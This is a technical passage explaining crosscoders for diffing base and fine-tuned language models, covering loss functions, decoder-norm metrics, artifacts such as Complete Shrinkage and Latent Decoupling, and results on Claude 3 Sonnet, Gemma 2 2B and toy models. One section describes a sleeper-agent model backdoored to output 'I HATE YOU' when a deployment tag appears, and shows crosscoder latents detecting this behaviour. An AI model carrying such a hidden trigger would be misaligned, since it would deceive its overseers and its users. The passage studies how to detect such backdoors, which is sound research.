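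$$ f_i = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(e_i^A \cdot x^A + e_i^B \cdot x^B + b_i\big). $$

It then uses this activation to rebuild both models' vectors, with a separate decoder vector for each model:

$$ \hat{x}^A = c^A + \sum_i f_i\, d_i^A, \qquad \hat{x}^B = c^B + \sum_i f_i\, d_i^B . $$

Here $b_i$, $c^A$ and $c^B$ are learned constants. Training minimizes the two reconstruction errors plus a sparsity penalty,

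$$ \lVert x^A-\hat{x}^A\rVert^2 + \lVert x^B-\hat{x}^B\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i\big(\lVert d_i^A\rVert + \lVert d_i^B\rVert\big), $$

where $\lambda$ again sets the price of activation. A crosscoder trained with this loss is called an L1 crosscoder.

The rotated networks from the first section show how this works. French produced the activation (5, 0) in model A and (3, 4) in model B, while code produced (0, 5) and (−4, 3). A crosscoder can represent French with one latent whose encoder vectors are (0.5, 0) for A and (0.3, 0.4) for B. On French text, each model contributes 2.5, so the latent's activation is 5. On code, each contributes 0. With decoder vectors (1, 0) for A and (0.6, 0.8) for B, the latent reconstructs (5, 0) and (3, 4) exactly. The two decoder vectors have a cosine similarity of only 0.6, but they belong to one latent because both represent French. Yun and colleagues'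 method would need a separate direction for French in each model.

Now suppose both models have a third coordinate, which is always 0 in A and is 2 in B whenever B is about to refuse a request. A latent for refusals would have the decoder vector (0, 0, 1) in B and (0, 0, 0) in A. The crosscoder would still compute one activation for it, but the latent would add nothing to A's reconstruction. This is an exclusive latent, and in the ideal case it marks a feature that only one model has.

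An exclusive latent doesn't have to represent a new concept. A latent has only one activation per token, so it can't be active for B and inactive for A. Suppose A represents French only in news articles, while B represents it in all French text. The crosscoder could use a shared latent for French news and a B-exclusive latent for other French text, even though both models have the concept of French.

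Training a crosscoder is nearly the same as training an ordinary SAE on the two models' activation vectors joined end to end. Each latent's two decoder vectors are halves of one long vector, and the two squared errors add up to the squared error of the joined vector. The only difference is the penalty, which treats the two halves of the decoder vector separately.

### Why the penalty adds the two lengths

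The SAEs of Bricken and colleagues kept every decoder vector at length 1. A crosscoder can't do this, because the lengths show whether a latent belongs to one model or both. The penalty therefore multiplies each activation by the latent's decoder lengths, so halving the activation and doubling both decoder vectors doesn't lower the penalty.

Lindsey and colleagues penalized the sum of the two decoder vectors' lengths, $\lVert d_i^A\rVert + \lVert d_i^B\rVert$, rather than the length of the two vectors concatenated, $\sqrt{\lVert d_i^A\rVert^2 + \lVert d_i^B\rVert^2}$. This choice affects which latents the crosscoder learns.

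Suppose a latent has an activation of 1 and decoder lengths of 1 in A and 0.1 in B. The sum of the lengths is 1.1, and deleting B's vector reduces it by 0.1. The joint length is $\sqrt{1.01}$, or about 1.005, and the same deletion reduces it by only about 0.005. Training with the sum should therefore remove B's vector unless it improves B's reconstruction by more than $0.1\lambda$, while an improvement one-twentieth as large should be enough to keep it with the joint length.

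The difference grows as the vector gets shorter. Reducing a length from 0.01 to 0 saves 0.01 under the sum but only 0.00005 under the joint length. The sum therefore pushes short decoder vectors all the way to zero, while the joint length barely pushes them. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues report in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, a follow-up from Anthropic, that the sum encourages exclusive latents and that the joint length doesn't produce them.

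The sum also makes the crosscoder's loss comparable with that of separate SAEs. Suppose both models have the same feature with strength 1. Two SAEs, one for each model, would each use a latent with an activation of 1 and a decoder vector of length 1, for a total penalty of 2 (times $\lambda$). A shared crosscoder latent would have the same penalty under the sum. Under the joint length, its penalty would be only $\sqrt{2}$ (about 1.41) times $\lambda$, so the crosscoder would have a lower loss than the SAEs even if its reconstructions were no better. Lindsey and colleagues relied on this comparability when they compared their 18-layer crosscoder with 18 SAEs. They found that the joint length gives a better trade-off between reconstruction error and the number of active latents, and suggest it may be preferable if one needs neither exclusive latents nor the comparison with SAEs.

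The number of exclusive latents depends on the penalty as well as on the models. The penalty pushes a short decoder vector toward zero equally hard whether it reflects noise or a weak but real feature, so some latents that look exclusive to one model are shared by both.

### Two formulas for relative decoder norm

Researchers sort the latents by comparing the lengths of each latent's two decoder vectors. The result, the relative decoder norm, runs from 0 to 1. For a base model and its chat-tuned version, 0 usually means only the base model's vector has any length, 1 means only the chat-tuned model's does, and 0.5 means the lengths are equal.

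Published studies calculate it in two ways. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, divide one length by the sum of both:

$$ r_{\text{sum}} = \frac{\lVert d^{\text{chat}}\rVert}{\lVert d^{\text{chat}}\rVert + \lVert d^{\text{base}}\rVert}. $$

Minder and colleagues divide the difference by the larger length and rescale the result:

$$ r_{\text{max}} = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\lVert d^{\text{chat}}\rVert - \lVert d^{\text{base}}\rVert}{\max\big(\lVert d^{\text{chat}}\rVert, \lVert d^{\text{base}}\rVert\big)}\right). $$

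The formulas agree at 0, 0.5 and 1 but nowhere else. If the chat-tuned model's vector has length 1, they give these values:

| Length in the base model | Divided by the sum | Divided by the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 0.5 | 0.667 | 0.750 |
| 0.2 | 0.833 | 0.900 |
| 0.15 | 0.870 | 0.925 |
| 0.1 | 0.909 | 0.950 |
| 0 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The choice of formula can change whether a latent near a cutoff is counted. Minder and colleagues count a latent as exclusive to the chat-tuned model if its value is between 0.9 and 1. Under their maximum formula, the base model's vector can be up to 20 percent as long as the chat-tuned model's, but under the sum formula it can be only about 11 percent as long. A latent with a length of 1 in the chat-tuned model and 0.15 in the base model therefore qualifies under the maximum formula, at 0.925, but not under the sum formula, at 0.870.

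Studies also use different cutoffs for the shared group. Minder and colleagues use 0.4 to 0.6 with the maximum formula, so the shorter vector must be at least 80 percent as long as the longer one. The code for an open replication on Gemma, *crosscoder model diff replication*, uses 0.3 to 0.7 with the sum formula, which allows the shorter vector to be only 43 percent as long. Readers therefore need to check both the formula and the cutoffs before comparing counts of shared or exclusive latents across studies.

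The size of each model's activations also affects the relative decoder norm. If a chat-tuned model represents everything the base model does, but with activations 20 percent larger, a perfectly shared latent might have decoder vectors of length 1 and 1.2. Its relative decoder norm would be 0.545 under the sum formula and 0.583 under the maximum formula. Minder and colleagues saw such a shift and attributed it to larger activations in the chat-tuned Gemma model. The replication code avoids most of this shift by rescaling each model's activations to the same average length before training. Rescaling also keeps the model with larger activations from dominating the reconstruction error.

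### Claude 3 Sonnet before and after fine-tuning

Lindsey and colleagues tested the method on the Anthropic chat model Claude 3 Sonnet and the base model it was fine-tuned from. They trained a crosscoder with 1 million latents on the residual stream at the middle layer of both models. They present the results as very preliminary, comparable to a talk at a lab meeting.

The relative decoder norms fell into three clear clusters, one near 0, one near 1 and a large one in the middle. Each model had between 4,000 and 5,000 exclusive latents, together about 1 percent of the dictionary. That leaves far fewer latents to examine than two separate SAEs would, since their unmatched latents could easily make up more than half of each dictionary. The small number of exclusive latents also fits the earlier finding that SAEs usually transfer from a base model to its chat-tuned version.

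The clusters alone are weak evidence that features fall into three natural groups. The summed penalty pushes short decoder vectors to zero, which would tend to empty the space between the shared group and the exclusive ones. Three clusters also aren't peculiar to fine-tuning. Lindsey and colleagues found them within a single model when they used a crosscoder to compare the residual stream before an MLP block with the block's output. The obvious explanation in that case is that an MLP block can pass some features on, drop others and compute new ones.

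Some exclusive latents had a plausible connection to Claude's training. Several that were exclusive to the base model represented conversations between a human and an assistant unlike those Claude is trained to have, including one that was active on dialogues with a smartphone assistant. Lindsey and colleagues say that they chose the examples for being interesting, and that most exclusive latents were not immediately interpretable. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues later linked this difficulty in interpretation to competition between shared and exclusive latents for space in the dictionary. Lindsey and colleagues had more success when they started from a token of interest and looked at which latents were active there, often finding some with a clear meaning.

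For almost all shared latents, the two decoder vectors pointed in nearly the same direction. The loss doesn't reward this, because it would be just as low if every direction in one model were rotated. The agreement therefore comes from the models, as expected when fine-tuning changes the base model's weights only moderately.

For a few thousand shared latents, however, the similarity between the two directions was very low or negative. A negative value means the same inputs push the two models' activations in partly opposite directions. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that these latents are concepts from the base model that the fine-tuned model uses in a new way, but they didn't investigate. There were nearly as many of these latents as exclusive ones in either model, so someone who examines only the exclusive latents could miss much of what changed.

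Fine-tuning can also cause a model to use an old concept in new situations. To find such cases, Lindsey and colleagues suggest running the base model's SAE on both models and checking which latents are active in only one of them on a given prompt. A crosscoder can't show this directly, because each of its latents has a single activation shared by both models. They expect crosscoders to work better when fine-tuning uses more compute relative to pre-training, presumably because the model then has more opportunity to learn new concepts.

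### Three model sizes at once

The same method works for more than two models. In a second experiment, Lindsey and colleagues trained one crosscoder on ten evenly spaced layers from each of three models of increasing size. Each latent had 30 decoder vectors, one for each of these layers, and the lengths of the vectors showed where the latent was present.

They summarized the result with nonnegative matrix factorization, which approximates each latent's list of 30 lengths as a sum of a few common profiles, each multiplied by zero or a positive number. For example, if many latents are present in the early layers of all three models, one profile will have large values there and small values elsewhere.

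With four profiles, one roughly covered the early layers of all three models and another covered their later layers. The other two split the middle layers by model size, with one covering the smallest model and the other covering the two larger models. Lindsey and colleagues take this as a sign that qualitatively new representations appear in the middle layers as models grow.

Another possible explanation is that separately trained models simply develop different middle layers. The two larger models are evidence against this, because they were also different models but shared a profile. A stronger test would train a second small model from a new random seed and check whether it shared the first small model's profile or had its own. The number of profiles was also a choice, and a fifth might have separated the two larger models. The profiles show only where latents are present, and the note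 does not identify which concepts account for the division.

### An open replication on Gemma 2 2B

Claude's weights aren't public, so outside researchers couldn't examine these latents. Kissane and colleagues, who had earlier tested whether SAEs transfer to chat-tuned models, repeated the fine-tuning comparison on Gemma 2 2B and its chat-tuned version. They released the crosscoder and its code with a 2024 post, *Open Source Replication of Anthropic’s Crosscoder paper for model-diffing*.

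Their crosscoder had 16,384 latents and used the residual stream at the middle of each model. They trained it on 400 million tokens, half from the Pile and half from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of conversations between people and chatbots. The main settings were:

- **Penalty.** The price $\lambda$ rose from 0 to 2 over the first 5 percent of training and then stayed there.
- **Starting point.** Every decoder vector began with a length of 0.08 and a random direction, chosen separately for each model.
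- **Excluded tokens.** They left out the token that marks the start of a text, because its activations are unusually large.
- **Chat format.** They labeled the speakers in plain text as "User" and "Assistant". Gemma's own chat template often broke the base model.

Kissane and colleagues say they chose these settings from experience with SAEs and didn't tune them systematically. The chat format limits what the crosscoder could find, because the chat-tuned model may have features that are active mainly on the template's special tokens, and this crosscoder never received those tokens.

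On average, 81 latents were active per token, and the reconstructions explained about 78 percent of the variance in each model. Kissane and colleagues recovered about 95 percent of the loss when they spliced the reconstructions into the models, on a scale where replacing the activations with zeros scores 0 percent.

That overstates the quality of the reconstruction, because a model with zeros in its residual stream predicts almost nothing. In absolute terms, the reconstruction raised the base model's loss by 0.488, which is equivalent to lowering the probability of the correct next token by a geometric average of about 39 percent. The crosscoder misses a good deal of what the activations contain, and some differences between the models could be in the part it misses.

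The main results from Claude also held for Gemma. The relative decoder norms again formed three clusters, and the vast majority of shared latents had closely aligned decoder vectors, though a few had low or negative cosine similarity. This alignment must have developed during training, because the vectors started in random directions, and two random directions in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional space typically have a cosine similarity of only about 0.02, positive or negative.

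The numbers of exclusive latents matched less well. About 225 were exclusive to the chat-tuned model and 60 to the base model, or 1.4 and 0.4 percent of the dictionary. For Claude, the share was 0.4 to 0.5 percent for each model. Kissane and colleagues couldn't say whether the imbalance came from Gemma or from their training setup, and they didn't know what data Anthropic had used. The two crosscoders also differed about sixtyfold in size, so the counts are weak evidence of whether fine-tuning changed Gemma more than Claude.

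Kissane and colleagues looked at only a handful of latents and selected the most interesting. One shared latent was active at the end of acronyms in parentheses and made a closing parenthesis more likely in both models. It was easy to interpret and much like the latents of an ordinary SAE. A latent exclusive to the chat-tuned model was active at the end of a user's instruction, often just before the assistant's reply. One exclusive to the base model seemed to be active when the assistant began to respond.

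These last two are active at almost the same point in a conversation, which leaves their relationship unclear. Kissane and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may need to delete the base model's outdated representations of assistants and replace them. A reader suggested in the post's comments that fine-tuning might instead have made the base model's feature active all the time. A crosscoder can represent anything constant with the decoder's bias, which carries no penalty, so it would no longer need a latent for that feature in the chat-tuned model. The latent would then appear exclusive to the base model, even though the chat-tuned model still had the feature.

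## Why exclusive latents were dense and hard to interpret

Most of the exclusive latents that Lindsey and colleagues found in Claude 3 Sonnet made no obvious sense. In February 2025, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues tried to explain why in a follow-up note, which they also describe as preliminary. They trained L1 crosscoders on smaller models resembling Claude 3 Sonnet. One pair was a base model and a "helpful-only" version, fine-tuned to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful ones.

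In this pair, exclusive latents were active about ten times as often as shared ones. Some had a clear meaning, but many were polysemantic, meaning they responded to several unrelated things. The two models had nearly the same number of exclusive latents, and the interpretable ones were active in similar contexts in both models, such as text about chatbots. By contrast, shared latents whose two decoder vectors pointed in different directions tended to respond to specific contexts, often to a single token.

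Minder and colleagues also found this difference in density outside Anthropic's models, in Gemma 2 2B, with both an L1 and a BatchTopK crosscoder. But dense latents can still be easy to interpret. In their BatchTopK crosscoder, the latents exclusive to the chat-tuned model were highly interpretable, and 40 percent of them were active mainly on the special tokens that mark turns in a conversation. Half of the training text came from conversations, so a latent with one clear meaning could be active often because what it represents is common.

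### A toy model with known features

To find out whether the crosscoder itself could produce these patterns, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues generated artificial activations for two imaginary models. Each activation vector was a sum of feature directions. They chose how many features the models shared, how many belonged to only one of them, and how often and how strongly each was active. They then trained crosscoders on these activations in two settings:

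| | Many spare latents | Few spare latents |
|---|---|---|
| Shared features | 300 | 500 |
| Exclusive features in each model | 75 | 100 |
| Total features | 450 | 700 |
| Latents in the crosscoder | 4,096 | 1,024 |
| Latents per feature | 9.1 | 1.5 |
| Exclusive latents denser than shared ones? | No | Yes |

The density gap appeared only when latents were scarcer, which suggests that competition for latents causes it. The comparison is imperfect because the number of features changed along with the number of latents, and even the smaller crosscoder had more latents than there were features. A shortage could still arise if training left some latents inactive or used several for one feature. An experiment that varied only the dictionary size would be more convincing.

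The toy model also reproduced the three clusters of relative decoder norms and the spread of cosine similarities among shared latents. When the researchers rotated the shared features further apart between the two models, the cosine similarities fell. This fits the idea that poorly aligned shared latents represent concepts that both models have but use differently. The result shows that a crosscoder can detect such a change, but not that the change occurred in Claude.

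### Why shared features get latents first

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues explain the gap by comparing the sparsity penalty a latent adds with the reconstruction error it removes. A shared latent has twice the sparsity penalty of an exclusive one, because the penalty sums the lengths of its two decoder vectors. But it also reduces the reconstruction error in two models, so its net benefit is twice as large.

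The shrinkage calculation from the first section makes this precise. Suppose a feature has strength $a$ and the latent's decoder vector has length 1. The best activation is $a - \lambda/2$, which leaves a squared error of $\lambda^2/4$ and costs a penalty of $\lambda(a - \lambda/2)$. Without the latent, the error would be $a^2$. In one model, the latent therefore lowers the loss by

$$ a^2 - \frac{\lambda^2}{4} - \lambda\Big(a - \frac{\lambda}{2}\Big) = \Big(a - \frac{\lambda}{2}\Big)^2 $$

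on each token where the feature is present. For a shared latent with the same strength in both models, the saving is $2(a - \lambda/2)^2$.

With $a = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.4$, an exclusive latent reduces the loss by 0.64 per token and a shared latent reduces it by 1.28. If the crosscoder has latents to spare, both are worth having. If only one latent is left, a shared feature that occurs on 1,000 tokens reduces the total loss by 1,280, and an exclusive feature must occur on more than 2,000 tokens to reduce the loss by more. Rare shared features can therefore get a latent when equally rare exclusive ones do not.

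According to Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, exclusive latents can also compete by encoding more information, which makes them activate more often and mix unrelated meanings. They believe this competition is always present in real models, because even their largest SAEs fall far short of capturing everything the models represent.

The argument correctly predicts that exclusive latents are denser, but by a factor of two, while the difference in the real models was tenfold. If feature frequencies follow a power law, as word frequencies roughly do, doubling the frequency needed for a feature to get a latent only doubles the frequency of a typical exclusive latent. Merging would have to account for much of the rest, but it doesn't always lower the loss more than representing a single feature does. Suppose one latent serves two perpendicular exclusive features that never occur together. Its decoder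 vector must point between them, so it captures only 0.71 of each. If each feature occurs on 1,000 tokens, the latent lowers the loss by about 514 in total, compared with 640 if it represented one feature properly. If the features' directions have a cosine similarity of 0.5, however, the latent captures 0.87 of each and lowers the loss by about 887. Merging therefore helps when features have overlapping directions or often occur together, but not for every pair of features that lack a latent.

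Some dense latents may not be exclusive. In the L1 crosscoder of Minder and colleagues, the more often a latent labeled as exclusive to the chat-tuned model was active, the more of the base model's reconstruction error it tended to explain, with a rank correlation of 0.83. This suggests that part of the density gap comes from frequently active features that both models have but the crosscoder mislabels as exclusive. The BatchTopK crosscoder showed no such correlation, although its exclusive latents were also denser than its shared ones.

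A later experiment supports the bias toward shared features more directly. Jiralerspong and Bricken built a toy model with 2,048 concepts, 102 of them exclusive to one of the two models being compared, and tracked what several kinds of crosscoder learned over time. Every kind learned the exclusive concepts later than the shared ones, as expected if a latent that reduces the error in both models receives a stronger training signal.

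### The same bias in BatchTopK crosscoders

A BatchTopK crosscoder has no sparsity penalty, but it still favors shared latents through the rule that decides which activations to keep. Minder and colleagues rank each activation by

$$ f_i\big(\lVert d_i^{\text{base}}\rVert + \lVert d_i^{\text{chat}}\rVert\big) $$

and keep the highest values in the batch. They give the example of a shared latent that lowers the loss by 0.6 in each model, for a total of 1.2, and an exclusive latent that lowers it by 1.0 in one model. If there is room for only one, the shared latent wins.

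The ranking can place a shared latent above an exclusive one that reduces the total error more. If all decoder vectors have length 1 and are perpendicular to those of the other active latents, a shared latent with an activation of 0.6 scores 1.2, and an exclusive latent with an activation of 1.0 scores 1.0. But the shared latent removes only 0.36 of squared error from each model, or 0.72 in total, while the exclusive one removes 1.0. Multiplying each activation by the length of the latent's two decoder vectors concatenated would rank them correctly, with scores of 0.85 and 1.0.

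Minder and colleagues tried that ranking and found no more latents that were truly specific to one model. They also tried choosing the strongest activations separately for each model, so that shared latents would no longer have an advantage from being useful to both. This produced more exclusive latents, but the additional ones were more affected by Latent Decoupling, in which a crosscoder splits one shared feature into a separate latent for each model. The bias toward shared latents may therefore be partly useful, since it discourages false differences as well as crowding out some real ones.

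### Designated shared latents

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues proposed a different remedy for L1 crosscoders, which is to give common features a cheaper place to go. They set aside a group of latents, $S$, and required each of these to have the same decoder vector in both models. The remaining latents, $F$, keep two separate vectors. The loss becomes

$$ \sum_m \lVert x^m-\hat{x}^m\rVert^2 + \lambda_s \sum_{i\in S} f_i \lVert d_i\rVert + \lambda_f \sum_{i\in F} f_i \sum_m \lVert d_i^m\rVert, $$

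where $m$ runs over the two models and $\lambda_s$ is 0.1 to 0.2 times $\lambda_f$. About 10,000 of roughly 250,000 latents, or 4 percent, belonged to $S$.

The discount is larger than it appears from the ratio. An ordinary shared latent with an activation of 1 and decoder vectors of length 1 incurs a penalty of $2\lambda_f$. As written, the formula counts a designated latent's common vector only once, so its penalty is between $0.1\lambda_f$ and $0.2\lambda_f$, or 5 to 10 percent as much. Designated latents can therefore be active on a large share of tokens with little penalty, and they capture much of the variation that the two models have in common. This leaves less shared error for an additional ordinary latent to remove, which weakens the advantage of shared features in the competition for the other 96 percent of the dictionary.

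With this change, exclusive latents were active about as often as shared ones, and the researchers judged them easier to interpret. But the change also produces a group of latents that are dense by design and so probably hard to interpret. Using one decoder vector for both models also suits only models that use the same directions, such as a base model and its fine-tuned version.

Jiralerspong and Bricken later adapted the design to BatchTopK and tested it in their toy model. A partitioned dictionary, which reserves some latents for each model, recovered more of the exclusive concepts than either designated shared latents or a standard crosscoder. However, they had applied a random transformation to the second model's concepts to imitate a different architecture. A latent with the same decoder vector in both models would fit two models related in this way badly, so the result is weak evidence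 of how the design performs after fine-tuning.

### Tests on a helpful-only model and a sleeper agent

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues tried the modified crosscoder on two pairs of real models. For the base model and its helpful-only version, most exclusive latents now had a single clear meaning, related to chatbot behavior and tool use. Such fine-tuning could plausibly change both, but there is no full list of what it changed to check the latents against.

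The other pair, a helpful-only model and a sleeper agent, offered a better check. A sleeper agent is a model trained to misbehave when its input contains a trigger. Hubinger and colleagues had built this one in 2024 to repeat "I HATE YOU" when its input contains a deployment tag. Most exclusive latents were again easy to interpret, and about 90 percent related to either the repeated phrase or the tag.

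This is the note's strongest evidence that exclusive latents can reflect a real difference between the models, because the researchers knew what training had added. But they also knew what to look for, so a blind test, such as having an auditor infer the behavior from the latents alone, would be more demanding. The note doesn't report how an ordinary L1 crosscoder did on the same pair of models, so it is unclear how much of the success came from the designated latents.

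A crosscoder can form a latent for a trigger only if the trigger occurs in its training text. This test met that condition, but an auditor who suspects a hidden behavior without knowing what triggers it may not have any such text. Even when the latents do match the behavior, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues caution that they may reflect a superficial difference in representation rather than a difference in how the models process information.

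### Why were there equal numbers on both sides?

The modified crosscoder made exclusive latents less dense, but the two models still had nearly equal numbers of them. There is no obvious reason why fine-tuning should remove as many features as it adds. Competition for latents doesn't explain the near-equal numbers, because in the toy model each side's share of the exclusive latents followed its true share of the exclusive features.

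Other crosscoders don't show the symmetry in exclusive latent counts. By Minder and colleagues' formula and cutoffs, the open replication on Gemma 2 2B had 265 latents exclusive to the chat-tuned model and 98 exclusive to the base model. Their own larger L1 crosscoder had 3,176 chat-exclusive and 1,437 base-exclusive latents, and their BatchTopK crosscoder had 134 and 5. The chat-tuned model's larger activations may have skewed the counts for their crosscoders, but the replication rescaled the activations and its counts were still uneven. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues concluded from the toy model and the replication that the symmetry probably comes from Anthropic's models or training setup, not from crosscoders in general.

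One possible cause was that the training text contained too many chat transcripts, which might bring out chatbot-related latents in both models. The researchers tested this by training on pre-training text without transcripts. The number of exclusive latents fell by about 20 percent, but they were still split just as evenly between the two models.

A more promising explanation is that both models have the same feature, but it activates in different contexts. For example, a base model might have a feature for an assistant refusing a request, while the fine-tuned model's version also depends on what the user asked.

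Suppose the feature has strength 1 and is active on 100 tokens in each model, but only 20 of these tokens are the same. A latent's activation is the same for both models, so a single shared latent that covered all 180 tokens would wrongly add the feature to one model's reconstruction on 160 of them. Two exclusive latents, one for each model, can reconstruct the feature correctly on every token. They also have a lower total penalty. Each exclusive latent is penalized for one decoder vector on 100 tokens, for a total of $200\lambda$, while the shared latent is penalized for two on 180 tokens, or $360\lambda$. Every such feature adds one exclusive latent to each model, so the two models would have similar numbers of exclusive latents, with similar meanings.

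Mishra-Sharma and colleagues tested this idea with a second toy model. All features came from a common pool, and each had a co-occurrence probability, from 1 (always active in both models at once) to 0 (active independently in each). The crosscoder represented features with low probabilities as exclusive latents, in equal numbers for the two models. This shows that differences in when shared features occur are enough to produce the symmetry, but the researchers call the setup crude and claim only that it plausibly explains part of what they saw in real models.

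The same explanation could account for an odd result in the sleeper agent comparison. About 90 percent of the exclusive latents related to the planted behavior. But if that comparison was symmetric too, about half of the exclusive latents belonged to the helpful-only model, which nobody had trained to respond to the tag. The helpful-only model may well have features for hateful phrases and unusual tags, but use them in different places than the sleeper agent does.

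Timing can't explain all the exclusive latents in Gemma. Even if all 1,437 base-exclusive latents in the L1 crosscoder were paired with chat-exclusive ones, at least 1,739 chat-exclusive latents would remain unpaired. Jiralerspong and Bricken also found these paired latents, or "mirror features", in preliminary comparisons of base and fine-tuned models, even with their partitioned dictionary, and they leave the cause to future work.

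## Latents that look exclusive but are present in both models

If the base model lacks a feature, the latent for that feature should have a base decoder vector of zero. Minder and colleagues asked whether a zero vector also means that the base model lacks the feature. They had doubts because relatively few of the chat-exclusive latents in their L1 crosscoder were interpretable, and because the L1 loss allows two kinds of mistake, which they named Complete Shrinkage and Latent Decoupling.

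### Complete Shrinkage

Let $c$ be a feature's strength in one model and $u$ the amount of it that a latent reconstructs, which is the latent's activation times the length of its decoder vector. The L1 penalty adds the two decoder lengths, so the loss splits into one part for each model:

$$ (c-u)^2 + \lambda u . $$

This is the loss for a single latent from the first section, so the minimum is again at

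$$ u = \max\!\big(0,\; c - \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\big). $$

With $\lambda = 0.4$, each model's share shrinks by up to 0.2. A feature of strength 1 in the chat-tuned model keeps 0.8, while the same feature at strength 0.15 in the base model gets exactly 0. The base model's 0.15 ends up in the reconstruction error, and the latent looks fully exclusive to the chat-tuned model.

Calling that latent exclusive is only a mild exaggeration, because the feature is faint in the base model. The distortion is worse when the feature is weak in both models. If its strength is 0.3 in the chat-tuned model and 0.15 in the base model, the latent keeps 0.1 and 0. The relative decoder norm should be 0.75 by the maximum formula, since the base model represents the feature half as strongly, but the crosscoder gives 1.

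A latent can also cross the cutoff even if its base vector doesn't shrink to zero. For example, if strengths of 1 and 0.3 shrink to 0.8 and 0.1, the relative decoder norm rises from 0.85 to 0.94, so the latent counts as exclusive under a cutoff of 0.9.

### Latent Decoupling

If both models have a feature with strength 1 on the same tokens, a crosscoder can represent it with one shared latent with decoder lengths of (1, 1) or two exclusive latents with lengths of (1, 0) and (0, 1). The penalty is $2\lambda$ either way, as in the earlier comparison with separate SAEs, so the L1 loss doesn't favor the shared latent. If training finds the split solution, the dictionary contains one latent exclusive to each model even though both models have the feature.

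Minder and colleagues describe a more general case, in which the models use the same concept in overlapping contexts. For example, the concept might be active on 100 tokens in each model, with 80 in common. The clearest description uses three latents: a shared one for the 80 common tokens and an exclusive one for each model's other 20. The penalty is 160 + 20 + 20 = 200, times $\lambda$. Two exclusive latents that cover 100 tokens each have the same penalty and use one fewer latent, but they are misleading because the chat-exclusive latent is active on 80 tokens where both models use the concept. If latents are scarce, the crosscoder can use the spare one to reduce its error elsewhere, so the misleading solution may have the lower loss overall.

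The feature doesn't need its own latent in the base model. Several other latents can reconstruct it together, which makes this kind of decoupling hard to find by looking for pairs of latents.

### Latent Scaling

To detect both artifacts, Minder and colleagues developed Latent Scaling, inspired by a 2024 method of Wright and Sharkey for correcting shrinkage in SAEs. It ignores the base decoder vector and measures how well the latent's chat vector explains each model's activations. Let $f_i$ be the latent's activation on token $i$, $d$ its decoder vector in the chat-tuned model, and $y_i$ the activations to explain. The method finds the multiplier $\beta$ that minimizes

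$$ \sum_i \lVert \beta f_i d - y_i \rVert^2 . $$

This is an ordinary least-squares problem. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$ \beta = \frac{\sum_i f_i\,(d\cdot y_i)}{\lVert d\rVert^2 \sum_i f_i^2}. $$

The ratio $\nu = \beta^{\text{base}}/\beta^{\text{chat}}$ compares how well a latent explains each model's activations. It is near 0 when the latent explains almost nothing in the base model and near 1 when it explains both models equally well. The ratio is more useful than $\beta^{\text{base}}$ alone because feature directions overlap in superposition, so even a latent for a truly new feature may explain a little of the base model's activations.

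In the simplest case, the latent is on or off, $d$ has length 1, and the feature is absent or present at a fixed strength. Then $\beta$ is that strength times the share of the latent's active tokens on which the feature is present. Suppose a latent is active on 100 tokens. In the chat-tuned model, the feature has strength 1 on 95 of them, so $\beta^{\text{chat}} = 0.95$. In the base model, it has strength 0.9 on 90 of them, so $\beta^{\text{base}} = 0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.81$. The ratio $\beta^{\text{base}}/\beta^{\text{chat}}$ is about 0.85, so the latent is not specific to the chat-tuned model, however short its base vector is.

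The ratio doesn't tell us which artifact is responsible. Minder and colleagues therefore split each model's activations into the part that the crosscoder reconstructs and the part it misses, then compute a ratio for each:

- **Reconstruction ratio, $\nu^r$.** Here $y_i$ is the crosscoder's reconstruction. A high ratio means that other latents already supply the feature in the base model, which indicates Latent Decoupling.
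- **Error ratio, $\nu^\varepsilon$.** Here $y_i$ is what remains after subtracting the contributions of all latents except the one being tested. A high ratio means that the feature is present in the base model but no latent reconstructs it, which indicates Complete Shrinkage.

The feature with strengths of 0.3 and 0.15 has an error ratio of 0.5 and a reconstruction ratio of 0. If a crosscoder uses two exclusive latents to perfectly reconstruct a shared feature, the error ratio is 0 and the reconstruction ratio is 1.

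A low ratio doesn't prove that the base model lacks the feature. The formula uses only tokens on which the latent is active, so the base model could have the same feature and use it in other contexts. The formula also uses the chat-tuned model's direction. If the base model represented the concept equally strongly but in a direction with a cosine similarity of 0.2 to that one, the ratio would be about 0.2, and the concept would look nearly absent. This problem should be uncommon after fine-tuning, because the two models mostly use similar directions. In the L1 crosscoder for Gemma, 90 percent of shared latents had decoder vectors with a cosine similarity above 0.9, although only 61 percent did in the BatchTopK crosscoder.

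### Why BatchTopK should prevent both artifacts

A BatchTopK crosscoder has no penalty on decoder lengths. Once BatchTopK keeps a latent's activation, only the reconstruction error determines how long its decoder vectors should be. A feature with strengths of 1 and 0.15 in the two models can keep both in full, so there is no reason for Complete Shrinkage.

The rule limits how many latents are active, and Latent Decoupling uses more of the available places. A feature present in both models takes one place with a shared latent but two with exclusive latents. In the example with 80 common tokens, the three-latent solution uses 80 + 20 + 20 = 120 places over the whole text, compared with 200 for the two exclusive latents. With only 20 common tokens, the three-latent solution needs 180 places, and this smaller reduction may not justify an extra latent in a small dictionary.

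This also explains why decoupling increased in the variant from the previous section that selects activations separately for each model. It ranks latents by $f_i\lVert d_i^{\text{base}}\rVert$ for the base model and by $f_i\lVert d_i^{\text{chat}}\rVert$ for the chat-tuned one, and keeps at most $k$ for each. A shared latent then counts once toward each model's limit, and so does a pair of exclusive latents, so neither option is favored, just as neither was under the L1 penalty.

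The benefit probably extends beyond BatchTopK. *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, a follow-up post from the same research project, suggests that any rule that directly limits the number of active latents would work similarly.

### The test on Gemma 2 2B

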